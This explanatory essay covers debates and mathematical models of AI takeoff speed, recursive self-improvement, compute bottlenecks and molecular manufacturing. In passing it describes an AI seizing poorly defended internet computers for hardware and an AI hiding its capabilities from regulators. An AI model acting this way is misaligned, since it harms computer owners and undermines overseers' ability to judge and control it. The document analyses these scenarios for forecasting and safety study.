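Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode. One of his examples of stalling was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster and can also work on itself. If it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time it saves to look for more speedups, the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. Another example was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s and which had rules of thumb for improving its own rules of thumb. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before, but it soon ran out of useful changes to make to itself. Yudkowsky thought it had started with far too little intelligence to keep going.

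Yudkowsky expected an AI that did not stall to improve very quickly. For its rise to take years, the returns to each improvement would have to diminish at just the right rate, even as the AI changed its software and acquired more hardware. He called this an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole". He also said that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, and a commenter asked how he could then call a gradual one unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers may not know exactly where an asteroid will go, but they can still know that it would have to pass through a very small region of space to hit the Earth.

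This is a good answer if the region really is small, and its size depends on the generation time. Suppose that a soft takeoff means capability doubles somewhere between once a decade and once a year. If k stays constant, it has to fall within these limits:

| Length of one round | k for one doubling a decade | k for one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.0002 | 1.0019 |
| One month | 1.006 | 1.06 |
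| One year | 1.07 | 2 |

If each round of self-improvement takes a day, the range of returns that would produce a soft takeoff is so small that an AI would land in it only by luck, but if each round takes a year, the range is wide enough that landing in it would be no surprise. The argument for a hard takeoff therefore assumes short rounds, which is the premise that critics such as Kelly and Szabo dispute most convincingly.

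Yudkowsky would say that k won't stay constant, because a better AI gets more out of each round. That makes a steady pace less likely. But k can also fall as the AI uses up the easy improvements, and the mathematical models of self-improvement differ mainly over which effect is stronger. The same commenter pointed out that an AI would develop at a human pace at first anyway, since people would do all the early work on it, perhaps for many years, and would make its parts for some time afterward.

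Yudkowsky thought a sudden supply of computing power might free an AI from that schedule. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents more. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster, so the changes would still take five years. But every later improvement would run on the extra hardware and have more effect, much as extra uranium gives each neutron more atoms to hit. The scenario becomes a hard takeoff only if those later gains are large.

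### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns would not diminish steeply comes from human evolution. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, and the two lines split only several million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. The gap in achievement is enormous by comparison, since only humans build things like nuclear reactors.

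He also argued from the pace of evolution. If each gain in intelligence were ten times harder to find than the last, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But he wrote in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection produced these gains without any understanding of brains. In a footnote, Yudkowsky called his summary "incredibly oversimplified".

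He contrasted the growth of brains in the human line, about fivefold in five million years, with a successful AI, which might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He doubted that a larger number of minds could substitute for a better one, because four chimpanzees together do not equal one human. This is a reason to doubt that copying an AI many times would do as much as enlarging it.

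The comparison is good evidence that there is no barrier just below human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about what lies above it. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2008 that it only "lightly suggests" a threshold, since millions of years leave time for a long series of separate improvements.

Most of the gap in achievement between a chimpanzee and a nuclear engineer comes from knowledge that people accumulated and taught one another. Modern humans existed for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and their brains changed little between the first farms and the first nuclear reactors. Better brains made it possible to accumulate this knowledge, which is Yudkowsky's point. But an AI that learns from human writing gets most of it at the start, so it can't make the same leap by acquiring culture.

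Another objection is that only an intelligent species can ask how it became intelligent. Perhaps evolution rarely goes so smoothly, and we see a fast rise because we are the lucky case. A reader answered that such luck should be spread across all of evolutionary history, not concentrated in the last few million years. That answer weakens the objection, but one successful species is still a very small sample.

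### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson preferred to compare AI with earlier changes in the growth of the whole economy. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) estimated world output over the last two million years and found that three eras of steady exponential growth described it well. His *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), published in the same IEEE Spectrum special report as Jones's and Nordmann's articles, put the doubling time at about 250,000 years for the hunter-gatherer population, about 900 years for the farming economy and about 15 years for the industrial economy.

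Each change of era made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. Hanson wrote that if the pattern held once more, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing his fifteen-year doubling time for the industrial economy by 250 and by 60 gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. The shorter range fits a different estimate in his 1998 paper, in which industry's underlying doubling time was about six years and the world had not yet reached it.

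The difference comes from how he joined the eras. Adding four exponential curves gave a doubling time for the next era of anywhere from 18 days to four years, while a formula that let one era blend into the next gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He preferred the blended version, which implied that growth was still speeding up toward a six-year doubling time. That has not happened, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years.

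The early data are thin as well. Hanson had 54 data points for two million years, and only two of them replaced the old guesses for the time before 10,000 BC. Above all, he had only two changes of era to learn from, hunting to farming and farming to industry. They show that growth can speed up a great deal and stay fast, but not how much it would speed up next time, or when. One of his comparisons implies that the next change was already overdue in 2008, and another puts it around 2075.

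Hanson also made an economic argument that doesn't depend on the pattern. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so a machine that could do most human jobs would affect nearly the whole economy. He thought that even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of manufacturing capital, a small part of the economy. Companies could make machine workers much faster than parents can raise children, the cost of those workers would fall with the cost of computing, and heavier use of computers would make computers improve faster. None of this requires machines smarter than people. Hanson expected them to be emulations, or uploads, of particular human brains.

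Hanson was the skeptic in the debate, but he still forecast very fast growth. If the next change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he thought, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. Society would have a few years to react, and many owners would share the gains.

Yudkowsky objected that the earlier changes left human brains as they were, so their pattern is weak evidence about a change that doesn't. Hanson replied that any new event is unique in some descriptions and familiar in others. He said earlier innovations had also opened up new ways to grow, and the task was to choose the most useful description. Hanson's description is supported by data, but those data can't include the feature in dispute, and there are almost no data to support Yudkowsky's description, which does include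 it.

### Engelbart and the small insights

Hanson also looked for a self-improvement project that people had already tried. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge once it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team went on to develop the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he demonstrated them, along with video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals. He had the right idea years before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson saw no sign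 that the tools had made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights built up across a large community of makers and users, not just a few big ones.

Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop was too weak, because a computer mouse doesn't design a better mouse. He guessed that a computer gave its user a 10% advantage, and people still had to do most of the work. Hanson found 10% absurdly low for a modern office, but Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the gains that went into making still better tools. He wrote that things would have gone differently if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

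Both explanations could be true. Engelbart's project shows that a clear vision, a head start and a real loop of self-improvement are not enough for a takeoff when people supply nearly all the thinking, but it isn't evidence about what happens when the tools supply it. His inventions did eventually change the world, over decades and through a whole industry, which is how Hanson expected AI to change it.

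In this exchange, Hanson said that one competitor is more likely to pull far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning brings resources that help it win again. A large lead is less likely when rivals can copy each other, share technical standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement.

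Hanson thought the conditions for a large lead would rarely hold. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage in which he notes that a local explosion starts with one small team finding a single big innovation in AI software. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said innovations of that size are very unusual, because most innovation consists of many little things and citation counts show no academic field in which a few papers account for most of the progress.

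Yudkowsky argued that although knowledge seems to help produce more knowledge, discoveries spread across borders, which keeps the leading country from getting further and further ahead. The improvements an AI makes to its own code may not spread so easily.

### Christiano's weaker machines

In 2018, Christiano argued for gradual change without relying on brain emulations. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate the world economy has ever reached. Even Hanson's schedule, in which annual doublings begin three years after the first clear sign, leaves barely enough time for a four-year doubling to come first.

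Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds a powerful machine, someone will usually build a slightly worse one, and that a slightly worse version of something transformative is still very useful. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is great at it, and should moderately speed up AI progress first. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

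Chimpanzees are a problem for this view, because they are only slightly less capable than humans but have had no industrial impact. Christiano replied that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. Companies that sell AI are trying to make it useful, so they look for such changes and adopt them early. The reply is strong, and "Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds" gives the chimpanzee comparison less weight because of it.

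When the two men debated in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that AI progress should look different from evolution's, because AI developers aim for generality. But he argued that humans evolved to chip handaxes and outwit each other, and the same brains turned out to be general enough to do physics and build nuclear plants. He saw no reason to assume that an AI with most of the necessary generality would arrive well before one with all of it, or have a proportionate share of its effect.

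He doubted that economic output would give much warning in any case. Regulators can keep a useful machine off the market for years, and a cunning enough AI might hide what it can do. Even steady progress can have sudden effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 might lead to a minor paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 would transform society.

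Yudkowsky's favourite precedents were the atomic bomb and the first airplane, which worked where earlier attempts had not. Christiano preferred ships, computers and chess programs, which had improved gradually. Both could list many more examples, but the bomb is more instructive than most because it had a weaker precursor. The Chicago pile ran more than two and a half years before Hiroshima and had no noticeable effect on the economy. So Christiano's argument requires precursors that are useful roughly in proportion to their power. That is more plausible for AI than for bombs, because a company can sell a mediocre assistant.

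### How the forecasts have fared

By 2026 nobody had built a brain emulation that could do a person's job, and machines that learn from data had advanced much further than Hanson expected. In the 2019 interview he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Nobody has built AGI, so he could still be right, but few people who follow the field would now be so confident. He also liked Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered largely by hand, and titled one of his posts in the debate "I Heart Cyc". Yudkowsky said that such a database contained no intelligence however large it grew, and he was right that learning mattered more than stored facts.

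Yudkowsky was less successful at predicting how machines would learn. He expected progress to depend on deep theoretical insight, and suspected that a midsize computer cluster would then be enough for very fast, high-quality thinking. Developers instead got most of their gains from fairly simple methods, enormous amounts of data and computing power, and many small refinements. A commenter came closer in December 2008, predicting that an AI's code would be short and already well optimized, and that its mind would consist mostly of a vast number of learned values. People roughly understand how a single neuron works but not how the whole brain does, and the AI might understand itself no better.

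Reliance on training also slows recursive self-improvement, because testing a new method on a large model can take weeks or months. In a nuclear pile, a longer delay between generations of neutrons slows the chain reaction. By that analogy, the range of conditions that would produce a soft takeoff is much wider than it looked in 2008.

So far, Hanson has been more accurate than Yudkowsky about locality. Several companies in more than one country have built systems of similar ability, and they copy one another's methods and buy chips from the same few suppliers. Hanson listed these as conditions that would keep a leader's advantage small. No basement project has come close to matching these companies, because the strongest models cost too much to train. But that expense has also limited the race to a few very rich competitors, whereas thousands of firms spread the Industrial Revolution. If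 one competitor automated its research and kept the results secret, its lead might grow as Yudkowsky described.

Christiano was right that AIs would be mediocre researchers before they were great ones. Companies used the mediocre ones to write code and run experiments while people still set the direction. He also predicted that world output would double in four years before it doubled in one. It hasn't come close to doing either, so his prediction hasn't been refuted, but Yudkowsky was right that AI could become very capable before it had much effect on economic growth.

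Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term even when humans still do almost all the work, and by that definition it has begun. Yudkowsky meant an AI that can do AI theory and redesign its own thinking, and he did not expect an explosion before that point. Years of gradual progress under human direction are therefore evidence against his picture of how people would build AI, but much weaker evidence against his forecast of what happens once AI can take over the research.

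## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Yudkowsky thought that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff. Other people have tried at least to calculate what it would take for self-improvement to speed up instead of fizzling out, and most of their recent models come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the AI's capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. The constant k sets the initial speed, and p, the returns exponent, determines how the speed changes as the AI gets better. If p is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. It improves more than twice as fast if p is above 1, and less than twice as fast if p is below 1.

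If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the AI at first improves at a rate of 100% a year.

| p | A after t years | Time to reach 1,000 | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | about 61 years | 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | e^t | 6.9 years | as long as the last |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 1.94 years | 29% less time than the last |

At p = 1.5, the first doubling takes seven months, and the doubling from 500 to 1,000 takes less than ten days. The curve becomes vertical at year 2, when the formula divides by zero. In an August 2026 paper for Forethought, Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. When a model's curve becomes vertical, something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, must slow growth before that date.

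Only the middle row describes exponential growth, and it requires p to be exactly 1. At any p above 1, growth will outpace every exponential, so an explosion need not be exponential. This supports the singularitarians' claim that they don't need Kurzweil's curves. However, they do need a value for p, which they can't estimate from those curves without data on research effort.

The constant k matters as much as p for how sudden a takeoff would be. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that the pace of AI progress could rise by a factor of 2 to 100 as AI takes over the research. If k rose from 1 to 100, the AI with p = 0.5 would reach 1,000 in about seven months instead of 61 years, even though its growth rate would fall throughout. A large enough initial boost could therefore produce something close to a hard takeoff even if the growth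 rate never rose afterwards.

### Where the exponent comes from

The usual way to estimate p starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast at λ = 0.5. The exponent β again measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If the number of researchers stays fixed, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential.

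Human populations grow slowly, but AI researchers are programs. In a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which Ord describes, AI can already do research as well as a person, and A is the efficiency with which it uses computing power. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the number of AI researchers is C × A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies. Putting C × A in place of L gives

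dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the extra difficulty of the next one.

For example, take λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, so that p is 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, the lab has twice as many AI researchers, and they get 1.62 times as much done. But each further percentage point of improvement is 1.41 times as hard to find, so the growth rate rises by only about 15%. If β were 1 instead, p would be 0.7 and the growth rate would fall by about 19% with every doubling.

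If λ is 1, the historical values of β that Bloom and colleagues estimated would make p 1.8 for chips and less than −1 for the whole American economy. A modeler could therefore get an explosion or a stall just by choosing whether AI research resembles chip research or research across the economy.

Efficiency is also much easier to measure than intelligence, which is largely why modelers use it. Ord says the result is really an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But a thousandfold rise in efficiency by itself gives a company a thousand times as many researchers of roughly human ability. Predicting a vastly superhuman mind requires a further assumption about what those researchers would discover.

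### Estimates for AI software

Papers on this subject use the letter r for different quantities, and the difference is easy to miss because 1 is the critical value for both. Ord's r is the exponent p itself. In most of the published estimates, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the research effort doubles once. If research effort in Jones's equation grows at a steady rate, technology ends up growing λ/β times as fast, so this r equals λ/β. Converting it takes a value for λ:

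p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r)

Davidson and colleagues report that the research institute Epoch AI found values of r between 0.8 and 3.5 for efficiency gains in several areas of AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden adjusted the evidence for factors including other kinds of progress, and settled on 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table converts their figures and shows how long a thousandfold improvement would take at the same starting speed as before, with k at 1 per year.

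| r | p if λ = 1 | Time to reach 1,000 | p if λ = 0.5 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | about 21,000 years | 0.25 | about 240 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 4.1 years | 1.08 | 5.3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 1.4 years | 1.36 | 2.5 years |

The range runs from a stall to an explosion, so these data don't show which would happen. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%. They say the true chance is lower because that figure leaves out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

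The estimates are also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that a software explosion was plausible, based mainly on the returns to software research. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, its analysis and theirs both rely heavily on one set of estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. An error in those estimates would affect both analyses.

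Forecasters multiply computing power by software efficiency to get "effective compute". Davidson and colleagues estimate that increasing effective compute about a thousandfold has produced only one jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They think better software could increase effective compute by about thirteen more factors of ten before it reached its limits, which is about four such jumps.

With r = 1.2, λ = 1 and k = 1, the four jumps would take about four years, sixteen months, five months and seven weeks respectively. Together they would take just under six years, with the last three taking less than two. If automating the research made everything ten times faster from the start, all four jumps would take about seven months. That would be a hard takeoff by the definition based on months, if four jumps are enough to get from human level to vastly superhuman, which nobody knows. But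 the last jump would then take less than five days, which is far too short for developers to train a large model.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI that designs its successor has to wait for it to be built. Davidson and colleagues say that training a new leading model takes about three months. Improvements that don't require a new training run, such as adjusting a model that is already trained, take much less time. Better chip designs take many months to have an effect, because factories must be fitted out and enough of the new chips produced. Building new factories takes years.

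Ord argues that these delays change what kind of growth is possible. If a round of improvement always takes at least a month, an AI can complete at most twelve rounds in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on any given date, however large the gains are. It can still grow faster than any exponential. Suppose rounds take six months each and multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16. The AI is 1,024 times as capable after two years, and the next round multiplies that by 32.

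Growth of this kind can also occur without steps, although it then takes a special equation. One example is

dA/dt = A log A

Starting from A = 2, with time in years, capability passes a thousand after 2.3 years, a million after 3.0 and a trillion after 3.7. The number of digits keeps doubling about every eight months, but capability never becomes infinite in finite time. In continuous equations, growth like this occurs only in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. In models with a minimum generation time, it is the normal result of increasing returns.

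A curve can become vertical only if the rounds shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. An AI whose first round takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on would finish them all within four years. If the rounds took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, a million of them would take about fourteen years, but the total would grow without limit, so the curve would never become vertical. Ord finds that the gain from each round hardly matters when the rounds shrink fast enough, because even a fixed gain per round then leads to infinity. If the rounds shrink too slowly, no gain is large enough to make the curve vertical.

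How much less time each generation takes than the last also makes a large difference over an ordinary number of generations. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each one doubles the AI's capability, so ten improve it about a thousandfold.

| Generation time | First ten generations | Next ten |
|---|---|---|
| Six months every time | 60 months | 60 months |
| Halves each time, down to a floor of one month | 17.5 months | 10 months |
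| Halves each time, with no floor | just under 12 months | under nine hours |

In the middle row, the first three generations take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the other seven take a month each. From then on the AI doubles every month, so growth is exponential again, at six times the original pace. Ord thinks a real explosion might go through similar phases. Progress would start as an exponential at human speed, then climb faster than any exponential while the generation time fell. It would then settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and finally level off as the AI approached some limit. If he is right, what people usually call the "explosion" would be the transition between the two stretches of exponential growth.

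A takeoff in hours results entirely from leaving out the floor in the bottom row, so defenders of the fastest scenarios have to explain how an AI would do without one. Ord notes that the loops with the shortest delays cover only a small part of what makes an AI good. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving how models train takes months, and inventing a successor to the machines that print the finest chips could take decades. Eth and Davidson considered the possibility that an AI could also work on shortening training itself, with each success bringing the next generation sooner. All three agree that this can't go on indefinitely.

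If a large training run still takes three months when AI takes over the research, a three-month takeoff allows only one new model. Either that model would have to be an enormous advance, or most of the progress would have to come from changes that don't require a new training run. The growth equation can't be used to judge how likely either possibility is, because it assumes there is no wait for training. A slower takeoff is much easier to construct. With the one-month floor in the table, the AI would be about a million times as capable after 27.5 months.

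### Whether computing power stops the loop

Copies of an AI researcher still need computers to run experiments, and in a software-only explosion the supply of computers stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added this constraint to the growth equation. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labor can replace computing power. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Complements are like drivers and taxis, in that more of one helps little without more of the other.

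Suppose a lab's research depends equally on labor and computing, and it gets a hundred times as many researchers but no new computers. With σ at 2, its effective research effort rises about thirtyfold, and with σ at 1 it rises tenfold. With σ at 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double it.

In terms of p, Whitfill and Wu's results come out as follows, with γ for the weight of computing in research.

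| σ | p in the long run | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1 + λ − β | λ is larger than β |
| Exactly 1 | 1 + (1 − γ)λ − β | (1 − γ)λ is larger than β |
| Below 1 | 1 − β | β is below zero |

The bottom row practically rules out a software-only explosion. A β below zero would mean that ideas get easier to find as technology improves, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

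They tried to estimate σ from the spending of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years of data from between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily toward computing, then computing and labor must be good substitutes, and the size of the shift gives an estimate of σ. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

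Bigger models require bigger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ on the assumption that the input that matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its best model. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than salaries even as computing got cheaper. This estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

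The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is very solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong. The more optimistic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of computing. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold for an explosion, though the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

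The dispute is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. People who expect an intelligence explosion argue that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones. A lab that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the bottleneck, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once. To remove the bottleneck, the advantage would have to keep growing, with each generation of AI learning more from small runs than the previous one did. Skeptics reply that some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, so researchers eventually have to run large tests too.

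A bottleneck also takes time to limit research. With σ at 0.8 and equal weights, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could raise research effort up to sixteenfold before the shortage of computers stopped any further increase. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress each year and carry many of the dangers of an explosion. This would be a hard takeoff only if getting from human-level to vastly superhuman AI took a few years of research at the ordinary pace.

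The bottleneck applies only while the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI also takes over chip design, and at about 90% if robots also build the factories. For chips, they cite evidence that each doubling of research effort has historically produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. For factories, they argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Both routes get around the shortage of computers but take longer, so the scenarios in which acceleration looks more likely also look less like a hard takeoff.

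### Older models

These models predate the recent papers. Sandberg collected more than a dozen in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and many are versions of the same growth equation.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a mathematical model of self-improving AI in 1985. He assumed that human and machine computer scientists make computers cheaper, and that the price falls faster as their number grows. The same money then buys more machine scientists. If computing power per dollar was doubling every four years when the first such machines arrived, his equations reached infinity in less than five years at a high level of spending. With a hundredth of the spending, it took about 21 years, which is less than five times as long because the growth compounds.

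The roboticist Hans Moravec modeled a version of Vinge's argument, which assumes that computer speed grows exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge. When humans do the thinking, knowledge grows linearly and computers follow Moore's law. When computers do the thinking, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed. Their speed then follows dA/dt = A², or p = 2, and becomes infinite at a finite date. This agrees with Yudkowsky's point that Moore's law would not stay exponential once computers did the research. Moravec decided that he had been far too optimistic about how much knowledge speeds up computers, but several of the weaker assumptions he tried still led to infinite speed.

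In Kurzweil's model, knowledge and the power of technology drive each other, which produces ordinary exponential growth. He then added computing resources that grow exponentially by themselves and got double exponential growth, as in Ord's A log A example. Sandberg asks why those resources should grow at a fixed rate when better technology would presumably help to provide them. With even a little feedback from knowledge to resources, Kurzweil's equations would also go to infinity.

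In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil defended a model in which growth does not become infinite in finite time. He suggested that a network's value to each user grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord gives almost the same justification for his own example, with AI researchers in place of network users. Kurzweil also tentatively ruled out faster growth because he found infinite information implausible. This is a weaker reason, because an equation can describe many years of growth accurately even if it fails before reaching infinity.

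According to Sandberg, economists had often made a similar choice. Two of them, Hakenes and Irmen, required that a plausible model of knowledge neither reach infinity in finite time nor start from zero at a finite date. Only p = 1 meets both requirements, so they concluded that knowledge grows exponentially. This conclusion came from their requirements, not from data, so citing such a model as evidence against an explosion is circular.

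Hanson also built a formal model of his economic argument about machine workers. In the model, machines first make human workers more productive, then replace them as the machines get cheaper. The economy then doubles in months. Hanson left out any effect of this growth on the pace of invention, so his result doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

Sandberg concluded that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth, and that cheap copying of minds would probably have the same effect. He also complained of "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". The models he surveyed describe knowledge, population, money and computing power, but none explains how a mind of a given ability would design a better one. Recent papers have improved the related economic models but have not filled this gap, which Ord still describes as open in 2026.

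### What a curve can reveal while it is rising

Sandberg thought such models were most useful for making assumptions explicit and showing how much the results depend on them. The models show that anyone who expects an explosion from software alone must assume that λ is larger than β, that labor can replace computing, and that rounds of improvement become short. A critic can deny any one of these assumptions without saying whether technology has historically grown exponentially. But the values of λ, β and σ have to be measured, and for AI research the measurements are few and rough.

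More measurements might not be enough. Suppose an AI's capability grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone who assumes the equation with a fixed p would conclude that p is above 1 and that the curve will eventually become vertical. Ord points out that if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the curve never becomes vertical. Whether it does depends on how the returns behave at all higher levels of capability, which nobody can observe at the start. He would still count accelerating progress as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want AI companies to report their generation times, since the fastest kinds of growth require generation times to fall.

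The choice of scale also affects how growth appears. A capability that grows exponentially on one scale grows in a straight line on the logarithm of that scale, as in the argument over chess ratings. Ord shows that taking the logarithm doesn't affect whether a curve goes to infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Other changes of scale do affect this, as measures of reliability show. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI stopped making mistakes on some set of tasks, that average would become infinite, while its success rate would only reach 100%. An AI could go through this kind of explosion on routine office work and still be unable to do original research.

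Small errors in r matter most near the critical value of 1. With λ = 1 and k = 1, growth reaches a vertical asymptote after six years if r is 1.2 and after 21 years if r is 1.05. If r is 0.95, growth is slower than exponential and never reaches one. Existing estimates of r run from 0.4 to 3.6, so they would need to be many times more precise before forecasters could use them to rule a software explosion in or out.

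## Physics and laboratory evidence on molecular manufacturing

Singularitarians expected molecular manufacturing to spare a new AI the years it takes to build ordinary factories. After *Engines of Creation*, Drexler worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book about how gears, bearings, motors and chemical reactions would behave at molecular scale. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson wrote that little in *Nanosystems* "is likely to be very wrong", though he thought less of what Drexler wrote outside physical science.

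### From molecules to a factory

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing enormous numbers of other molecules in a liquid and letting them collide. They choose the ingredients and the temperature, but not where any single molecule goes. In Drexler's proposal, a stiff arm holds a reactive molecule at its tip, carries it to a chosen spot on a growing part and presses it there until a bond forms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by the nanotechnologists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, calls this mechanosynthesis and adds that the arm's push can supply energy the reaction needs. Drexler did not claim that such arms could build everything that could exist.

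The positions of the reactants can control a reaction by changing its energy barrier. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) calculates this barrier for a hydrogen atom on a silicon surface with a reactive carbon tip above it. Moving to the carbon would lower the energy by about 2 electron volts, but when the tip is far away, a barrier of about 1.2 electron volts keeps the atom on the silicon. The barrier shrinks as the tip approaches and disappears at a critical distance. The atom then crosses to the tip, even near absolute zero, and stays on it when the tip retreats.

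A single arm placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to build a gram of material, according to Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. Any useful system therefore needs a vast number of arms, and larger machines to join the small parts they make into bigger ones. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's example of a car that robots assemble from a thousand pieces. Smaller robots have assembled each piece from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Getting from molecules to a car takes only ten such levels.

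Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, designed a tabletop factory on this principle. Its basic unit is a fabricator, a computer-controlled machine that builds a block out of as many as 1.4 billion atoms. The block is about 200 nanometers wide (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter). Other machines press eight blocks together into a cube twice as wide, then eight of those cubes into a larger one, and so on. After 19 rounds the product is about 10.5 centimeters wide and weighs up to 4 kilograms. About 140 million billion fabricators have to work at once, inside a box less than a meter on each side.

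Joining the blocks would take seconds, and nearly all the time would go into placing atoms. Phoenix estimated that this would take about three hours, a figure he called plausible but not defensible. The factory would weigh about 9 kilograms and could copy itself in three or four cycles.

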